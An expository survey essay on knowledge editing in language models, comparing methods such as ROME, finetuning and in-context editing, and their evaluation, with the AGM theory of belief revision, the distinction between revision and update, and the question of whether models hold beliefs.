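# Knowledge editing in language models as rational belief revision

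## Fact edits in language models and the logic of belief change

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns many facts during training, and some of them are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to fix one fact is far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to change one answer without changing the rest of the model.

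Belief revision, an older subject studied in both philosophy and computer science, concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts something that contradicts them. Editing a model raises the same problem, because a fact is connected to other facts, and someone has to decide which of those should change with it.

Most work on editing represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A fact edit replaces the object with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the example of replacing Paris with Rome, which has become a stock example.

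### Ways of making an edit

Meng and colleagues changed the model's weights directly with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rests on a hypothesis about where the model stores facts. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a small subnetwork called an MLP. Meng and colleagues corrupted the network's internal states and then restored them piece by piece. They found that MLPs in the middle layers matter most for recalling a fact, specifically while the network processes the last part of the subject's name.

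ROME therefore treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A vector k∗ stands for the subject, averaged over a sample of short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". A search then finds a vector v∗ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome" when the table outputs it. A penalty in that search keeps the model's completions of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were before. The new matrix must return v∗ for k∗ and otherwise change the table as little as possible. The exact solution is Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces and Λ is a vector that depends on v∗. After the edit, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower with directions for the train to Rome.

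An earlier method of changing a language model's weights trains a second network to do the editing. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained this network to take a requested change and output an update to the model's weights, while constraining the model's predictions on other inputs to stay close to the originals.

Finetuning means training the model a little more on examples that state the new fact. It is simpler than ROME, but hard to beat for one edit at a time. In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) tested edits on zsRE, a set of factual questions. They got the requested answer 99% of the time with an ordinary optimizer, compared with 85% for the learned editor of De Cao and colleagues. A more extensive version, synthetic document finetuning, trains the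 model on many generated documents that present the chosen claim as true.

In-context editing leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples of how to use it. A simple version of it outscored the weight-changing methods on the tests that Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues measured how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They found that neither prompting nor ROME-style editing implants facts deeply, whereas synthetic document finetuning often does. Even finetuning gave brittle results when the new claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

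### What people want from an edit

Papers use different names for the goals of editing, but the goals are fairly stable. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the requested answer to the edited prompt. Paraphrase generalization is the share of reworded prompts on which it gives the new answer. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should complete "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" with "Rome". Locality is the share of supposedly unrelated answers that the edit leaves unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris. Meng and colleagues check this because a model could pass the other tests by becoming more likely to output "Rome" for any prompt. Ripple effects are changes in other facts that should follow from the edited one.

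Even the simplest of these scores can overstate how well an edit worked. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), methods with a reported success rate of 96.8% succeed only 38.5% of the time under more realistic testing. The largest cause of the gap is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece during scoring, revealing both the answer's content and its length.

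Locality scores depend a lot on which predictions the tester checks. On a dataset drawn from Wikidata (a public database of facts), Hase and colleagues found that a single finetuning edit left unchanged 59% of other predictions chosen at random, but 41% of predictions about other facts on the same subject.

The main problem here is in the definitions. De Cao and colleagues ask in one place for a change that leaves "all other predictions unchanged", and in another for one that alters a prediction only if a revised fact influences it. These demands differ whenever the revised fact has consequences. De Cao and colleagues test whether an edit carries over to paraphrases, and otherwise check that the old answers stay the same. Meng and colleagues say a good edit should change related facts for consistency and leave unrelated ones untouched. This is better, but the tester still has to decide which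 facts are related.

Papers still define "generality" differently. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses it to cover paraphrases of the edited question, while *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact.

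The most careful account of the consequences is the one from Cohen and colleagues. They picture the model's knowledge as a graph of triples and define the ripple effect of an edit as all the triples that must be added, altered or deleted "to reflect the world state after the edit". They then test six things within two steps of the edited fact. Applied to the tower, their criteria come out roughly as follows:

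- Logical generalization: location is transitive, so a tower in Rome is in Italy.
- Composition with facts about the new object: the river that runs through the tower's city is now the Tiber.
- Composition with facts about another subject: the best-known tower by Gustave Eiffel's company is now in Rome.
- Aliases: "La Tour Eiffel" has moved as well.
- Preservation: where a relation can have several objects, adding one leaves the others in place. (A new sibling for the musician Prince does not remove his sister Tyka Nelson.)
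- Relation specificity: facts about the tower that its location does not influence, such as its height, stay the same.

This improves on checking the Louvre, but the phrase "the world state after the edit" implies that there is only one such state. When an edit reports a real change, we can check what else is true by looking at the world. However, many edits in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark are deliberately false, replacing the original object with a random one of the same type, so there is no world in which to check what else is true.

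### Five beliefs about a tower

A small case makes the gap visible. Suppose that a model has these five beliefs, where "belief" means no more for now than an answer it gives steadily:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.
3. Rome is in Italy.
4. Whatever is in a city is in that city's country.
5. The tower was built for the 1889 Paris fair.

The edit adds the belief that the tower is in Rome. We also assume that nothing is in two cities or two countries at once, and we treat this as part of the logic, so it can't be revised. Belief 1 must therefore be removed. After that, there are several consistent ways to continue.

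| The tower's city | Its country | Built for the Paris fair? | What the model gives up, besides "in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Italy | Yes | That the tower is in France |
| Rome | Italy | No | That the tower is in France; belief 5 |
| Rome | France | Yes | Belief 3: Rome is now a French city |
| Rome | France | Yes | Belief 4: the tower is an exception to the rule |

All four outcomes pass the efficacy test, can pass on paraphrases, and leave the Louvre where it was. Most people will find the two French outcomes silly, and the transitivity test of Cohen and colleagues excludes them because the tester has already decided to keep beliefs 3 and 4. *EVEDIT* (2024) uses the term "deduction anchor" for beliefs held fixed while working out the consequences of an edit. Holding those two beliefs fixed is sensible, but the request "the tower is in Rome" does not specify it.

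It is harder to decide whether belief 5, about the fair, should survive the edit. If somebody dismantled the tower after 1889 and moved it to Rome, the belief survives. If the tower was always in Rome, it is odd to suppose that it was built for an exhibition in Paris. Relation specificity doesn't settle the question, because it protects the facts that the tower's location does not influence, and it is unclear whether the location influences this one.

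A benchmark still has to specify a correct answer to each question. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou et al., 2026) generates test questions from rules that a program mines from a database of facts. Under one such rule, spouses share a nationality, so if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the correct answer about her husband changes too. Spouses tend to share a nationality, but logic doesn't require it, and a tester with a strict idea of locality could count the same change as damage. In the best case reported for small GPT-2 models edited with ROME, the score was about 16 out of 100 on the edited questions and about 9 on the derived ones. Because the score on the edited questions is so low, the score on the derived ones is hard to attribute to a failure of inference.

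Actual edits can also produce results that the table doesn't cover. *But is it really in Rome*, a blog post on the limits of ROME, reports that after the Rome edit, a model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". In one run, it then added that the tower is in Rome. When the prompt said Rome instead of Paris, the model brought up the Colosseum. The edit had linked the words "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" but had not changed the link in the other direction, from city to tower.

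### The AGM model

Belief revision became its own field in the mid-1980s, growing out of work in computer science and philosophy. Programmers needed procedures for updating databases, and Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 were an important step. In the 1970s philosophers, especially Isaac Levi, had begun to work out what rational belief change requires. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a paper on what is now called the AGM model, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying the logic of "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* still places their model at the core of the subject.

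In the AGM model an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, K. For any set of sentences A, write Cn(A) for everything that follows logically from A. This operation obeys three conditions: A is part of Cn(A), more premises never yield fewer consequences, and applying Cn a second time adds nothing. A belief set is a set that already contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). No actual agent is like this. Levi's answer was to read K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has ever thought of them. (A belief base drops the requirement and lists only the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right.)

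There are three ways to change K. Expansion adds a sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its negation. Deleting p alone is not enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. The 1985 paper starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. There are usually many, so a selection function picks the best ones, and K ÷ p is the set of beliefs they all share.

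Revision, K ∗ p, accepts p and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity builds it out of the other two operations, with ¬p for "not p":

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

First make room for the new sentence by giving up its negation, then add it.

In the tower example, K contains "the tower is not in Rome", because the tower is in Paris and nothing is in two cities. That sentence must be removed. Removing "the tower is in Paris" is necessary but not enough. Since K is closed, it also contains "the tower is in France", which, together with "Rome is in Italy" and the rule about cities and countries, still implies that the tower is not in Rome. At least one of these three must therefore be removed too, and the selection function determines which. The intuitive choice is "the tower is in France", since the model believed it only because it believed the tower was in Paris, but a belief set does not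 record which sentences depend on which.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave a procedure for revising beliefs and also stated conditions that any rational revision should meet, whatever procedure it uses. These conditions are six basic postulates and two supplementary ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
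| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent ends up with nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and their joint consequences. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | The result contains no contradiction unless the new sentence is one. |
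| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p & q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Revising by "p and q" yields nothing beyond what comes of revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p & q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, then everything that comes of adding q to that result also comes of revising by "p and q". |

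The last two postulates together amount to one simple requirement. Suppose that after accepting that the tower is in Rome, the model still has no view on whether it is open on Mondays. Then learning "it is in Rome and open on Mondays" all at once should have the same effect as learning the first half and then adding the second. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that Inclusion and Vacuity are the special case in which the first half is a trivial truth. Camargo also stresses that the postulates describe rational revision, so an agent who breaks them is irrational rather than a counterexample to them.

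The eight postulates require little of the tower edit. The new sentence contradicts K, so expanding K by it yields every sentence. Any result therefore satisfies Inclusion, and Vacuity does not apply because it covers only sentences consistent with K. The remaining requirements for this single edit are mostly Success, Consistency and Closure, which means the result must place the tower in Rome, contain no contradiction, and include everything that follows from it. All four outcomes in the table of tower beliefs can meet these requirements. An agent that responds to any contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences also meets them, and in fact satisfies all eight postulates.

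### The nearest worlds

Adam Grove gave the theory a geometrical form in 1988 that makes the missing ingredient easier to see. A possible world is a consistent description of how things might be that settles every sentence as true or false. An agent's belief set corresponds to the region of worlds in which all the agent's beliefs are true, and this region shrinks as the agent believes more.

Nested circles surround the region, with worlds in the inner circles closer to what the agent believes. David Lewis had used the same picture for sentences of the form "if it had rained, the match would have been off". To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest circle that contains any worlds where p is true and selects all such worlds inside it. The agent's new beliefs are the sentences that are true in all the selected worlds. Grove proved that the revisions obtained this way are exactly those that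 satisfy the eight postulates.

Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. In every world in the innermost circle, which represents the original beliefs, the tower is in Paris. The outer circles include a world where the tower was moved to Rome after the Paris fair, one where it was built in Rome for a Roman exhibition, and one where Rome is a French city. If the world with the move is nearest, the edited model should place the tower in Italy and trace its origin to the Paris fair. If that world ties with the Roman exhibition world, the model should place the tower in Italy but leave open whether it was built for the fair. If the world with a French Rome is nearest, the model should still place the tower in France. Each of these arrangements gives a valid AGM revision.

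The theory uses an ordering of worlds to determine the result of a revision, but it doesn't supply that ordering. An ordering of the beliefs themselves by how reluctantly the agent gives them up, known as entrenchment, can be used instead and yields the same class of revisions. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey written with working systems in mind, say one of the main obstacles to using the theory is that it requires such preferences but offers little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

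### How the two literatures met

The researchers who built the first editing methods already wanted something like rational belief change. Peter Hase and his co-authors trace the idea to De Cao and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues, who they say all wanted a model's outputs to stay logically consistent after an edit. That reading is a little generous to De Cao and colleagues, who use "consistency" to mean agreement between a model's answers to rewordings of one question. Meng and colleagues come closer, because they want related facts to change too.

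In their 2023 paper, Hase and colleagues wrote of a model's "factual beliefs" where others had written "knowledge", because they considered belief the weaker notion. They also added two scores to the usual set, one for facts that the edit entails and one for facts about the same subject that it leaves logically open. Early in 2024, *EVEDIT* used some concepts from logic to define editing as an operation on a set of knowledge together with what a language model can deduce from it.

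Hase, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues made the argument explicitly later that year in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They argue that if editing has the same goals as belief revision, it inherits belief revision's unsolved problems, and better engineering will not remove them. The preprint lists 12 of these problems, and the journal version lists 13 in the same three groups.

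One group of problems concerns what an edited model should do. For instance, if it learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, should it treat both as American or both as Canadian? Another group concerns benchmarks, because even when a right answer exists, it may be very hard to label. If a new species turns out to be a vertebrate, for example, someone must decide how much more likely it is to be venomous. The last group concerns whether language models have beliefs to edit, since a model may only be imitating the many authors of its training text.

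The connection has since become routine. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents track their users' changing opinions, treats model editing as the main setting in which researchers have studied belief revision in language models, and cites Hase and colleagues on the tensions in it. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) directly cites the 1985 paper for the requirement that an agent withdraw the conclusions that new evidence contradicts and keep those it does not affect.

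## Checking that the model has beliefs to revise

Norms of belief revision apply only to things that have beliefs. A misprinted map that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is wrong but not irrational. So an evaluator should have some reason to think that an edited model has beliefs before faulting it for revising them badly.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply and the person breaks them. If an edited model outputs both that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that it is in France, we would like to know whether the model is irrational or arational.

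### Whether beliefs must aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to argue that language models have beliefs because a model knows the capital of France and knowing something implies believing it. We can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

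They answer that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. If I only imagine it, nothing is wrong with my imagining just because it is false.

A pretrained model, trained only to predict text, seems to have no states to which this standard applies. Training shapes its internal states to improve its predictions, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. The model may represent the world because doing so improves its predictions, but a simpler, false representation would not be defective if it improved them more.

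Further training may supply the missing standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly because they help the model produce true outputs, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states can then be beliefs. They think a camera feed or training text chosen for being true might do the same. They admit that raters can only reward what they themselves believe. Raters also reward qualities other than truthfulness. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) predicts that feedback based on human preferences will improve a model's conversation before it makes the model's output more answerable to the facts.

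If a model aims at truth, its beliefs should be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Pretraining alone doesn't give a model this reason for coherence, since the training text comes from people who contradict one another.

For credences, or degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Each credence can be scored by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower totals are better. If a model has credence 0.6 that the tower is in Paris and 0.6 that it is not, its total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 wherever the tower is. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.50 in either case. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some other set does better in every case, so anything that aims at accuracy should obey those laws.

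This is awkward for research on editing, which has used pretrained models with no training for truthfulness, including GPT-J, the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the standard GPT-2 models. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, no coherence norm applied to these models, so their missing ripple effects were not failures of rationality.

They also take an unusual view of the edit itself, as something done to a model from outside rather than the model's response to evidence. So norms for how beliefs should change over time, such as Bayesian updating, don't apply to present models, though norms for beliefs held at the same time still apply to the result, however it came about. In AGM terms, an edited model would still have to satisfy Consistency. Inclusion and Vacuity compare the new beliefs with the old ones, so they would at most be standards for the person making the edit.

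Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more open to the idea that pretrained models have beliefs. They object to inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth some of the time because doing so is useful. This is a good reply to the claim that a model "only" predicts text, but it doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who already accept that a pretrained model might represent the world accurately. The main question is whether a state must have truth as its purpose to count as a belief, or only has to function as one.

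The second option is easier to test. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth that meets four conditions, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when the wording does.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that tampering with it makes the output worse.

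Meeting one condition isn't enough. In earlier work, they tested a method that had used a model's internal states to judge whether statements of common facts were true, with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

### Simulators, databases and agents

A model might also have too many beliefs, in the sense that it reproduces those of many different people. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its writers believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles, each consisting of ten propositions by a single writer, without labels identifying the writers.

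Of the articles the model generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth word with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time. The model had learned what each type of author believes, but had no beliefs of its own about the toy world.

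Andreas concludes that a model trained on authors who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual author it simulates in a given context has them. He cites the preprint on "factual beliefs" by Hase, Diab and colleagues as work that assumes otherwise. If he is right, the edit request "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whose belief should change. An edit might change the belief of a simulated author of trivia questions but not that of a simulated author of travel guides.

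In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues also discuss the view that a language model is a kind of database. A database has no aim of being consistent. If it lists the Eiffel Tower under both Rome and France, whoever maintains it is at fault. On this view, an editor can't expect ripple effects and must enter each consequence separately.

On the agent view, the model has one set of beliefs that aims at truth, so we can fairly expect it to work out that the tower is now in Italy. Hase and colleagues think that training for truthfulness pushes models toward being such agents, but that nobody knows how far. They also doubt that ordinary editing could get such an agent to revise its beliefs. A few steps of training on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" look much like further text prediction, and neither pretraining nor human feedback required the model to revise a belief when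 the world changed. However, they cite a finding that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from noisy ones during finetuning, which is some evidence that editing could work.

### Two channels of confidence

If the model does have beliefs, an editor may want to change how strongly it holds one. A model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to words or through the meaning of the words. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter* could give the title a probability of 80%, or it could give a probability of 100% to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it".

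Now suppose we want to raise the model's confidence to 95%. The usual method would raise the probability of the title to 95%, but the model could still output "I am 80% sure." If we instead train it to produce a sentence that states its confidence, the title inside that sentence also becomes nearly certain, and anyone reading the probabilities will think the model is overconfident. We can't simply choose between the two methods, because we don't know whether a given model expresses its credences in its probabilities or in its words. Training on human feedback may move confidence from the probabilities into the words.

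Token probabilities and confidence ratings carry different information. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide later whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.62 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Ratings on a verbal scale scored 0.53 to 0.65. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer.

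Stated confidence also reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's internal state just after its answer explains 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain. Researchers still dispute whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how the comparison is measured.

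### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get credences from token probabilities. Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to whole propositions, so something has to connect them. Their Minimal Assent Connection does this by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) the total for all the ways of disagreeing. The credence is then

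cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask the model whether the tower is in Paris. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.10 to other forms of agreement, 0.10 to "no", and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is the probability of agreement divided by the probability of agreement or disagreement, which is 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives about 0.86, and the authors think this shortcut may be good enough in practice.

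The formula does not require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. This is deliberate, so that we can measure credences first and then check whether they are coherent. The method only captures the beliefs a model reveals, so it fails if the model lies.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same formula under another name and reject it. One objection is that it ignores replies like "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to p. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that comment on the model's own certainty so that they can compare those replies with the credence, which seems reasonable. But if a model nearly always replied "probably", the formula would calculate its credence from its few other replies.

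The other objection, that a model's measured credence depends on how the question is worded, is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but models can give different probabilities of "yes" to them. Any formula tied to one wording is therefore arbitrary. An evaluator can ask in many wordings and report the spread, but if the spread is wide, the model may not have a single credence.

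### Predicting choices from a single number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single hidden number can account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. This way, they avoid choosing one question as the true measure of belief.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a numerical probability in one, a rating or a range in two, and a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, in the other 13.

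The hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the model's degree of belief. The stated probability should vary around z. For each decision j, the chance of choosing "yes" follows

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). A stronger belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because, without it, a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour. After fitting the formula on some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new ones, inferred z from some of the answers, and predicted the rest.

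For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't help.

The prompts also included decisions that differ only in framing. Screening a patient whenever the chance of disease is at least one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models applied different thresholds across these framings, and often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models mostly applied the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, but don't convert them into probabilities consistently.

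In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Both this study and Kumaran find that stated confidence is good at predicting what a model will do, though their results may seem to conflict. This does not establish that the stated confidence is accurate.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the beliefs are held by the model, meaning its weights, or by an instance, meaning the weights plus the text of one conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, then drew five probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Answers from one line still helped to predict decisions in another, so the beliefs belong partly to the weights and partly to the conversation. An edit to the weights can directly change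 only the part that belongs to the weights.

These results are the best evidence so far that talking about beliefs in capable models is useful. They are less helpful for editing than they look, because the prompt supplied the evidence in every case, whereas an edit targets a fact the model learned in training. The tests also measured coherence only across many questions about one proposition, so a model could pass and still fail to connect "the tower is in Rome" with "the tower is in Italy".

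### What to measure before an edit

An evaluator can run most of the useful checks on the unedited model, and should also find out whether its training rewarded truthfulness. For the tower, the checks might look like this:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the tower is in Paris, and whether it is not, in many wordings | There may be no stable belief for the edit to replace |
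| Ask for the tower's country and the river nearby | The model was already inconsistent, so the same faults after the edit are not evidence against the method |
| Compare token probabilities, stated confidence and choices, such as bets | The editor has to say which of them the edit should change |
| Repeat the questions with different personas and fresh lines of reasoning | The belief may belong to a simulated author or a single conversation |

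A bad edit is hard to explain without these results. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes: the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, and a tendency to imitate its training text instead of keeping consistent beliefs. If the model was consistent before the edit and isn't afterwards, the method is the likely cause. Even then, the model may have learned "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is in France" as separate facts from text that contained both. Its answers would have agreed before the edit, but because the two facts weren't linked, changing one would not change the other.

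A model can fail the check without being irrational. Hofweber and colleagues point out that training a model first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness places conflicting demands on it, and it may contradict itself only because it learned the text well. To distinguish this from irrationality, they suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency is known, which nobody can do for the large models in use today.

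Researchers can still edit a model that fails these checks, but they should then treat it as a database, list every answer that ought to change, and test each one.

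## Deciding what kind of change the edit is: correction, update or supposition

Once an editor has reason to think that a model has beliefs, the editor must decide what kind of change to ask for. The request "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can mean three things, which call for different answers. It may be a revision, which corrects a mistake. In that case the tower has always been in Rome and the model was wrong. It may be an update, which reports an event. Perhaps workers moved the tower last year, and the model's answer was right until then. Or it may be a supposition, which asks the model to reason as if the tower were in Rome, perhaps for a story, without believing it.

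| Question | Correction | Update | Supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the tower? | Rome | Rome | Paris |
| Where was it in 1900? | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| Does its history with the 1889 Paris fair stand? | In doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Was a 1950 guidebook right to put it in Paris? | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it were in Rome, which country would it be in? | Italy | Italy | Italy |

An efficacy test includes only the first question, so it can't distinguish a correction from an update. Asking for the tower's present country doesn't help either, because the answer is Italy in both cases. The questions about 1900 and the guidebook do distinguish them, and also largely settle belief 5, about the fair, which the test for relation specificity left undecided.

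### Revision and update

The AGM model has a single operation for accepting a sentence that contradicts old beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that no single set of postulates suits every application. They reserve "revision" for new information about a static world and use "update" for changing a knowledge base when the world it describes changes, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5%.

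Gärdenfors (1992) explains the difference in *Belief Revision* with an example he credits to Winslett's (1988) *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*. An agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and it doesn't know which. It then accepts the sentence "the book is on the table".

Suppose an agent believes that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and somebody who looked at the table reports that the book is there. The report is consistent with what the agent believes, so the Vacuity postulate requires the agent to add it and give up nothing. Since only one of the two is on the table, the agent concludes that the magazine is not. If instead a robot has just put the book there, the agent has no reason to conclude anything about the magazine, which may already have been on the table.

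The two worlds that the agent considers possible show where the answers come apart:

| World before the input | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Stays | Stays |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Drops out | Becomes a world with both on the table |
| What the agent then believes about the magazine | It is not on the table | It may or may not be on the table |

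Revision selects the worlds with the book on the table that are nearest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. One of the agent's own worlds already has the book on the table, so revision keeps that world and drops the other. Update changes each world separately, as little as possible, so that the book is on the table, and then pools the results. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), the idea of treating each world separately came from Winslett, and Katsuno and Mendelzon put it into practice.

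Their postulate for it has a simple form in terms of belief sets. Let [K] be the worlds in which everything in K is true, and let w ⋄ p be what the agent would believe after updating by p if it were certain that w was the actual world. Then

K ⋄ p = ⋂ { w ⋄ p : w ∈ [K] }

After the update, the agent believes exactly what it would believe no matter which of the worlds it considers possible is the actual one. Katsuno and Mendelzon's original version, U8, applies to beliefs written as a single sentence. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that if the sentence is "μ₁ or μ₂", we can update each half separately and join the results with "or".

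Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares the other postulates. For a consistent belief set, update shares Closure, Success, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion with revision, and Inclusion follows. The main difference is that update replaces Vacuity with a weaker rule, which says that updating by p changes nothing if the agent already believes p. Update and revision also treat inconsistent belief sets differently, which matters for a model that contradicts itself. An inconsistent belief set has no worlds to change, so an update leaves it inconsistent, whereas revising by a consistent sentence makes it consistent.

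A language model could easily be in the position of the agent with the book. It might know that a museum owns exactly one of two versions of a painting, but not which. Suppose it is then given the edit "the museum owns the first version". If the edit fills a gap in the model's knowledge, the model should conclude that the museum doesn't own the second version. If the edit is made because the museum has just bought the first version, the model should remain uncertain about whether the museum also owns the second.

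The tower is a harder case for the theory because the model firmly believes that the tower is in Paris. Vacuity therefore doesn't apply, and the clearest difference between revision and update disappears. Bonanno cites a result by Peppas and colleagues that for any one consistent belief set, every revision function has an update operator that gives the same results. So calling the edit an update does not by itself preserve the belief about the fair. We preserve it by judging that the nearest worlds share our history up to last year, and neither theory supplies that judgement.

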